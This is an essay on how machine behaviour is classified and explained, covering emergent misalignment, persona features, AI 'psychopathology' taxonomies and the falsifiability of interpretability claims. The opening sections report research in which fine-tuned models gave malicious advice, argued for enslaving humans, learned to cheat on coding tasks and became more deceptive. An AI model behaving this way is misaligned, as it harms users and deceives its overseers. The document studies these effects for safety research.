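People can classify a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025, is a good test of such a class. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The answers did not mention that the code was unsafe. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for enslaving humans.

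*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not appear when the training answers contained secure code, or when the requests presented the insecure code as educational. So neither fine-tuning on code nor the insecure code by itself caused the effect.

The term "emergent misalignment" is more than a label for one odd result, because it suggested, correctly, that other narrow bad training would have the same broad effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After the training on car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank or starting a Ponzi scheme. Models also became misaligned when the researchers rewarded them for incorrect answers without giving them bad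 examples to copy.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect in four openly available models. They trained each on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another model grade the answers. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were misaligned. After training on good advice in the same subjects, at most one answer in 240 was misaligned.

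### Looking for a common cause

Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They compared the average activity of each feature before and after the bad training, on 44 prompts that might provoke misaligned answers, and kept the 1,000 features out of 2.1 million that had increased most. They then tested these by steering. If d is a feature's direction and α is a chosen strength, steering replaces the activations h at every token with

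h′ = h + αd

A positive α strengthens the feature, and a negative α weakens it. The researchers limited the strength so that no more than 10 per cent of answers became incoherent.

Ten features stood out. Wang and colleagues call the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature. It was active mainly on quotations from morally dubious characters, and on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a role to play. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the models trained on bad answers behave better. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character during its original training. Strengthening a malicious character would make the bad answers in the new data more probable, which reduces the loss, but it would also make the model adopt that character's other habits.

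This is close to what Boyd requires, because it offers a common cause for behaviours that occur together. It also led to new observations. When 5 per cent of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona feature was already clearly more active, although the models still scored 0 per cent on the misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0 per cent on the same test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive.

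Vetter and colleagues' results support the causal claim. When they strengthened a feature in Gemma 3 27B that responds to requests for an "uncensored" or "evil" assistant, 62 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, far more than after the bad training itself. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced misalignment after the medical training from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. They also steered with 50 features per model, chosen at random from those that had increased most. This produced almost no misaligned answers, so steering alone doesn't make a model malicious.

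But the cluster is less uniform than the word "persona" suggests. Of 126 features that Vetter and colleagues selected because their descriptions looked relevant, only 25 caused misalignment. How much a feature had increased during training did not predict how well it did so, and the features that best caused misalignment were not always good at removing it. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual mistakes, whereas a sarcasm feature could produce those mistakes. Different bad datasets also produced different mixtures of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Like jade, emergent misalignment could turn out to be several kinds of thing with one name.

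We also can't yet use the explanation to predict which data will cause misalignment. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the persona features, and found documents about villains, domination and manipulation. Training on these documents mostly made the models incoherent, though it might have been expected to cause misalignment if bad training works by strengthening these features. Training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o mini wrote from the same documents did cause misalignment, in up to 10 per cent of answers. Some of this came from the format or the artificial wording, since questions and answers based on random documents produced about 4 per cent in the same model.

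Wang and colleagues point out that their case was fairly easy. They already knew about the misbehaviour, they had prompts that brought it out, and the extra training was short enough to leave most of the model's representations unchanged. It is much harder to show that the same method would find a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

### Diagnosing machines

Other researchers have tried to classify all the ways AI systems go wrong, often borrowing from psychiatry. *Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025), by Nell Watson and Ali Hessami, lists 32 dysfunctions in the style of a diagnostic manual. A system that confidently invents facts, for example, has "synthetic confabulation". A shared vocabulary makes incidents easier to report and compare. But the diagnosis alone adds little to the observation that the system invents facts. It would explain more if systems with this diagnosis also shared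 some other property, such as responding to the same remedy.

*M-CARE* (2026), which presents 20 cases of what it calls behavioural disorders in AI models, makes this point with an example from medicine. In the seventeenth century the physician Thomas Sydenham grouped fevers by whether they came and went or stayed constant. This helped doctors recognise fevers, but malaria, typhoid and heart infections can all cause fevers that come and go, and each needs a different treatment. In the nineteenth century Rudolf Virchow began to classify diseases by what had gone wrong in the cells.

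*M-CARE* therefore groups its cases by cause. It separates "Shell" conditions, which are treated by changing the prompt, from "Core" conditions, which may require further training. This grouping predicts which remedy a case needs, so it is more informative than a list of symptoms, but it rests on only 20 cases, and new ones may require new categories, according to the paper. The division may also be hard to apply. Emergent misalignment, for example, usually comes from training, but Vetter and colleagues cite work that produced it with a few narrow examples in the prompt. The same behaviour can therefore have either kind of cause, and someone who saw only the model's answers couldn't tell which remedy to use.

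Words such as "paranoia" also suggest that a machine has something in common with a patient. *Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) argues that anyone who makes this claim should find a computation inside the model that keeps its structure in different settings and produces the behaviour. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which researchers would have to show that the machine's history caused the change, that only a process shared with people could explain it, and that it matches one theory of the human condition better than rival theories. The persona experiments give good evidence about the machine's history because they included models trained on good advice, but they weren't designed to test a likeness to people. A classification of machine behaviour can use the format of a psychiatric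 manual without needing such a likeness, because it can be judged by what it predicts about machines.

### Should researchers study networks as biologists study organisms?

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook propose that researchers investigate sufficiently complex AI systems as they would organisms. Researchers would break a capacity down into simpler functions, find the parts that seem to carry these out, change those parts to test whether they do, and then work out how the parts produce the capacity together. Kästner and Crook think that explanations of single decisions, such as highlighting the part of an image that mattered most, don't show how the system works, even together.

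Their best example is CLIP, a network that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness, and highlighting the parts of the image that influenced CLIP would show only that the label mattered. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Classifying the neurons this way let them explain the mistake and expect similar ones with other objects and labels.

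The comparison between networks and organisms is weakest on shared ancestry, which is where Boyd's account most needs it. Members of a species resemble one another because they share ancestors, but networks trained from separate random starts have no common ancestor. A fine-tuned model, however, inherits its weights from the original, which helps to explain why the same persona features were useful in so many of OpenAI's badly trained models. Classes of parts should therefore be more dependable within a family of models that descend from one another than across families.

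Simon and colleagues also compare the study of mechanisms to biology and their own theory to physics, and they add psychology as a third level, which covers a model's abilities, personality and goals. They regard mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative, which they think is natural because "semantically-meaningful functions resist mathematical characterization". They concede that their own mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself.

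Kästner and Crook's proposal applies only to systems that are complex enough. Simon and colleagues' remark is about subject matter, and implies that even a small network would be hard to describe mathematically if its functions had to do with dogs or honesty. In support, they invite the reader to write down a function that uses pixel values to tell dogs from cats. A trained classifier is such a function, and every step in it is arithmetic, but nobody can write down a short one. The example therefore supports Lillicrap and Kording's argument about the length of descriptions better than a claim about meaning.

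Mathematics can also describe meaningful parts without defining what they mean. Peng and colleagues' theory predicts which features a dictionary will contain from how often they are active and how they combine, whether they stand for trees, sidewalks or anything else. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues could plot the rate of misaligned answers against the steering strength, although a language model had to judge which answers were misaligned. Meaning comes into such work through the measurements, but the relations between them can still be quantitative.

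Nobody yet has a quantitative link between the levels. Wang and colleagues explain a change in GPT-4o's personality by the increase of a feature, and that increase by its effect on the loss. But their account doesn't give the amount of bad data needed, or the reason that making a quarter of the examples bad was enough for health advice when code took three quarters.

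## Can an explanation that is not a universal law be refuted?

Explanations based on classes and mechanisms can be tested, but a claim that something exists somewhere is harder to refute than a universal law. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, but no number of failed searches refutes the claim that a black swan exists somewhere. The claim "Somewhere in this language model there is a circuit for lying" has the same weakness, because anyone who fails to find the circuit may have looked in the wrong place.

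Most claims about a particular network apply beyond the cases already observed. A researcher might claim, for example, that a certain dozen components make a model choose the right name in sentences of a certain form. This is not a universal law, since it concerns one network, but it covers every sentence of that form, including those nobody has written yet. It also implies that the model will fail if someone disables the components. Claims differ in how much they rule out, but a claim is falsifiable if it rules out at least one possible observation, even if it doesn't apply to every network.

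### How many observations does a refutation take?

Popper measured this difference by counting the observations needed to refute a claim, and his example was the orbit of a planet. Suppose someone claims that the orbit is a circle, without giving its centre or size. Some circle passes through any three points that do not lie on a straight line, so refuting the claim usually takes at least four sightings. For example, sightings at (5, 0), (0, 5) and (−5, 0) fix a circle of radius 5 around (0, 0), and a fourth at (0, −4) would refute the claim because it does not lie on that circle.

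The four points are consistent with an elliptical orbit, because some ellipses pass through all of them. It takes five points to fix an ellipse, so in general only a sixth can refute the claim that the orbit is one. The number of points needed depends on how many constants the observer is free to adjust. A circle has three (two for the centre and one for the radius), and an ellipse has five (two for the centre, two for its length and width, and one for its tilt). Popper considered a theory with fewer such constants more falsifiable. He thought Kepler succeeded partly because he started with circles, which the data could clearly contradict.

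The formula for a language model's loss also has five constants, so it can usually be made to fit five trained models. The loss of a sixth could contradict it, though in practice more models are needed because losses vary a little from run to run. Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than enough models to test the formula, and it failed on five of them.

Fixing a constant in advance makes a claim easier to refute. If we already know that a circular orbit has the sun at its centre, only the radius is left to adjust, and a second sighting can refute the claim that the orbit is circular. Cagnetta and colleagues similarly calculated an exponent from the statistics of the text instead of fitting it to the losses.

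### From patterns back to exact tests

Hayek conceded that his pattern predictions rule out less than numerical forecasts do. *Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, Moldoveanu's introduction to a reprint of the essay, describes this as a hard choice between gaining insight and testing a theory against single measurements. Chaos theory at first seems to support Hayek. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that in some systems two almost identical starting points can lead to very different outcomes, so researchers can predict only the general kind of behaviour.

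But Moldoveanu replies that mathematicians can turn a prediction about a pattern back into one about a number, such as where order gives way to chaos. A standard equation for the size of an animal population shows how this works:

x(t+1) = r x(t)(1 − x(t))

Here x is the population as a fraction of its maximum and r is the growth rate. When r is 4, a small error in x roughly doubles at each step, so an error of one in a million ruins the forecast after about twenty steps. Yet the equation gives exact values of r at which the pattern changes. The population settles at one level when r is between 1 and 3, then alternates between two levels until r reaches 3.449, and cycles through four until 3.544. Chaos begins at about 3.570. An experimenter who could control r and saw the population start alternating at 3.3 instead of 3 would have refuted the equation without predicting a population far ahead.

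This answers Hayek only where someone knows the equation and can measure what goes into it. His equations for prices are missing constants, and without them nobody can calculate where a pattern should change. Networks are often a better case. We can test whether the sharpness levels off at 2/η without predicting each swing of the weights. By contrast, Zhong and colleagues had no theory of how strong attention must be before networks switch from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock, but networks that switched in the opposite direction would still contradict their result.

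### What Ayonrinde and Jaburi require of a mechanism

Falsifiability is one of four conditions in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic interpretability:

- **Model-level.** The explanation is about the network itself. A chatbot also includes a method for choosing words from the network's probabilities, and perhaps search tools, but these belong to the surrounding system.
- **Ontic.** It refers to things that are really there. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but there is no aether.
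- **Causal-mechanistic.** It goes from cause to effect step by step, without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but leaves out the steps.
- **Falsifiable.** It makes predictions that a test could contradict.

An explanation can cite a law or describe a mechanism. The law "All metals expand when heated" explains why a heated metal rod gets longer. A mechanistic explanation says that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. Both explanations can be tested, and the mechanistic one gives an experimenter more claims to check for mistakes.

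Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, add that a good explanation should be hard to vary, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. Someone can protect almost any claim by adding exceptions after it fails. They score an explanation E by

log Acc(E) − k(E)

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) measures how complicated E is. An explanation is hard to vary if every small change lowers its score. Suppose a researcher adds "except when the names are in capital letters". If this makes the observed results eight times more probable, it gains 3 bits (with logarithms to base 2). If the exception takes 20 bits to write down, the score falls by 17, so it was not worth adding. The formula is less objective than it looks, because different measures of complexity can rank the same explanations differently, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge.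 But it does put a price on excuses.

The whole programme depends on a further conjecture, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call explanatory optimism. The strong form is that people could understand everything that matters for the behaviour of an intelligent system, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they could understand most of it. The conjecture would be false if networks relied heavily on "alien concepts", which no explanation could convey to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not argue that it is true, but they say that interpretability researchers should consider changing direction if someone disproves the weak form.

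It is hard to see how anyone could disprove the conjecture as it stands. It applies only to systems within some "explanatory complexity class" that nobody has defined, so a defender could place any incomprehensible network outside the class. It also claims that explanations exist, and failing to find one does not disprove that. The Discretization Hypothesis is similarly vague about what counts as "another way" to get a benefit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest one limit, that the length of an explanation should grow more slowly than the number of weights. A proof that some trained networks have no such explanation would count against the conjecture, and Lillicrap and Kording's argument about incompressible knowledge is a possible starting point for that proof.

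### How researchers try to break a circuit

Claims about circuits are much easier to test. The usual example is Kevin Wang and colleagues' 2023 account of GPT-2. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In their account, some components detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the remaining name.

One way to test a circuit is to switch off everything outside it and check whether it still gives the same answers as the whole model. If the two agree on 940 of 1,000 sentences, the circuit's error is 0.06. A researcher can also switch off only the circuit, which should make the behaviour disappear. The result depends partly on whether the researcher switches off an activation by replacing it with zero, its average, or its value on another sentence.

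Swapping activations tests claims about what each part of a network does. Suppose a network computes XOR, so it outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Someone claims that it first works out "at least one input is 1" and "both inputs are 1", then outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. They also claim that a particular neuron carries "at least one input is 1". We run the network on the inputs 0 and 0, but give that neuron the activation it has when the inputs are 1 and 0. If the claim is right, the output should change from 0 to 1. The share of such swaps that give the predicted output is called the interchange intervention accuracy.

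Predicting how a model will behave on new inputs is often the hardest test of an explanation. If GPT-2 finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name, a sentence in which both names occur twice should cause mistakes. A predicted mistake is better evidence for the explanation than another correct answer, which many other explanations would also have predicted. The supposed circuit in Chinchilla did badly on a similar test, in which the format of the questions changed.

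### Many explanations that pass

Rival claims may all survive these tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. When they interpreted each neuron as a simple logical operation, such as "and" or "or", they found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or about 45,500 in all.

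They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for parts of the network that could be carrying them out. They found 159 matches with a perfect score on swaps, including some for each algorithm. Most of the explanations found in both directions were incompatible with one another.

By a rough count, a network of this size has about 10,000 possible circuits, even if we include only connections that lie on some path from input to output. The removal test still ruled out about 99 per cent of them. That leaves about 100, so an explanation can be falsifiable without being the only one that passes the test.

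The counts may also overstate how much the explanations disagree. The removal test does not require a circuit to be as small as possible, so some of the 85 may differ only by a connection that has no effect. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logical tasks at once, the number of surviving explanations fell as they added tasks, up to a total of four.

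As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 circuits that passed. Nobody can count all the circuits in a language model, so it is still unknown whether richer data and tasks would narrow the choice of interpretation there.

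Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that each network has a single true explanation of its behaviour. They argue that if an account predicts the activations at every layer, its success would be a miracle unless it was close to the truth. The XOR network is a problem for this argument, because incompatible accounts of it succeeded. However, their standard is stricter in one respect, since an account must cover the whole network, while a circuit may leave parts out. Méloux and colleagues themselves suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify every omission, which might eliminate many rivals.

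Other kinds of explanation besides mechanisms have this problem. For example, the two fits of the loss formula gave nearly the same total loss for Chinchilla but different contributions from its sources. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics also make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need to know which of several successful explanations is true. But the choice matters once two of them predict different results for an untried intervention, and trying that intervention can refute at least one.

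### Illusions and easy escapes

In *Illusions of Explanation in Deep Learning*, a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, the philosopher Raphaël Millière (2024) considered explanations that seem to reveal how a network processes information but are misleading. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe an example found by Makelov and colleagues. Changing a network's activations along the direction for a known feature altered its behaviour as expected, but so did changing them along a direction at right angles to it. The first experiment alone would have suggested that the feature was responsible, although its success did not single out that feature.

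Lin and Liu argue that "validation is not identification", because a successful intervention supports a causal claim only under certain assumptions, such as that the change did not activate a normally idle pathway. They examined ten well-known papers and found that none had a section stating such assumptions or a test that could falsify one of them, though three partly checked how sensitive their results were. The sample was small and hand-picked, and one person did the coding. The papers' main claims may still be falsifiable, since an intervention can fail even if nobody has written down its assumptions.

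A researcher's choice of method can matter just as much. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the circuit behind GPT-2's choice of names using thousands of combinations of published settings and an analysis plan fixed in advance. A program then wrote a short statement about each circuit, saying which layers dominated and how many components were involved. It produced statements for 7,561 combinations, and two statements chosen at random disagreed 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement was that the early layers dominated, and the next most common was that the late layers did.

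Some of the disagreement came from comparing large circuits with small ones. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked only which layers dominated, the disagreement fell to 27 per cent, against 38 per cent for random circuits, so the search had found some real structure. Mahale also measured how the circuits functioned and found hardly more agreement than chance would produce. The disagreement therefore does not seem to be the harmless kind other researchers have found, in which circuits with different parts carry out the same computation. The study covers one model and one task, and more than half of the combinations yielded no circuit, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere. They do show how easily someone could rescue a failed claim about a circuit by changing the settings.

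An explanation that is not a universal law can be refuted if researchers say in advance what would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends fixing numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. This matters most for claims about probabilities, which no single observation can refute. A probe for truth that is right 90 per cent of the time will still make some mistakes, but the chance that it gets 75 or fewer of 100 independent cases right is less than 1 in 50,000. A researcher could therefore reasonably agree beforehand to give up the 90 per cent claim if the probe gets 75 or fewer right.

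Researchers still seldom state their explanations of neural networks in a form that can be refuted. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that work on causes and mechanisms produces refutable hypotheses more often than pictures of what a network attends to, which mostly help to build intuition. Even so, it finds that many mechanistic claims fall short of this standard. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* describes a wider pattern in deep learning, where most successful results come from exploration and few from confirming a prediction made beforehand.

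### One claim of each kind

Each claim in the table is specific enough to refute, though only the first is meant as a universal law. Some may be false.

| Form | A claim about networks | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal law | In full-batch training at a fixed learning rate η, the sharpness stays near 2/η once it gets there. | Training continues normally while the sharpness climbs to 4/η and stays there. |
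| Phenomenological fit | The refitted loss formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of the same kind of text. | Such a model, trained in the same way, finishes with a loss of 2.10. |
| Correlation | A probe tells true statements from false ones 90 per cent of the time, including on subjects it was not trained on. | On a new subject, it gets only 60 out of 100 right. |
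| Classification | All misaligned versions of one model belong to a single kind, so weakening the same feature improves every one of them. | One version gives just as many malicious answers after researchers weaken the feature. |
| Mechanism | This network adds on a clock by averaging two points on a single circle. | Its scores for right and wrong answers stay just as far apart when the two numbers are opposite each other. |
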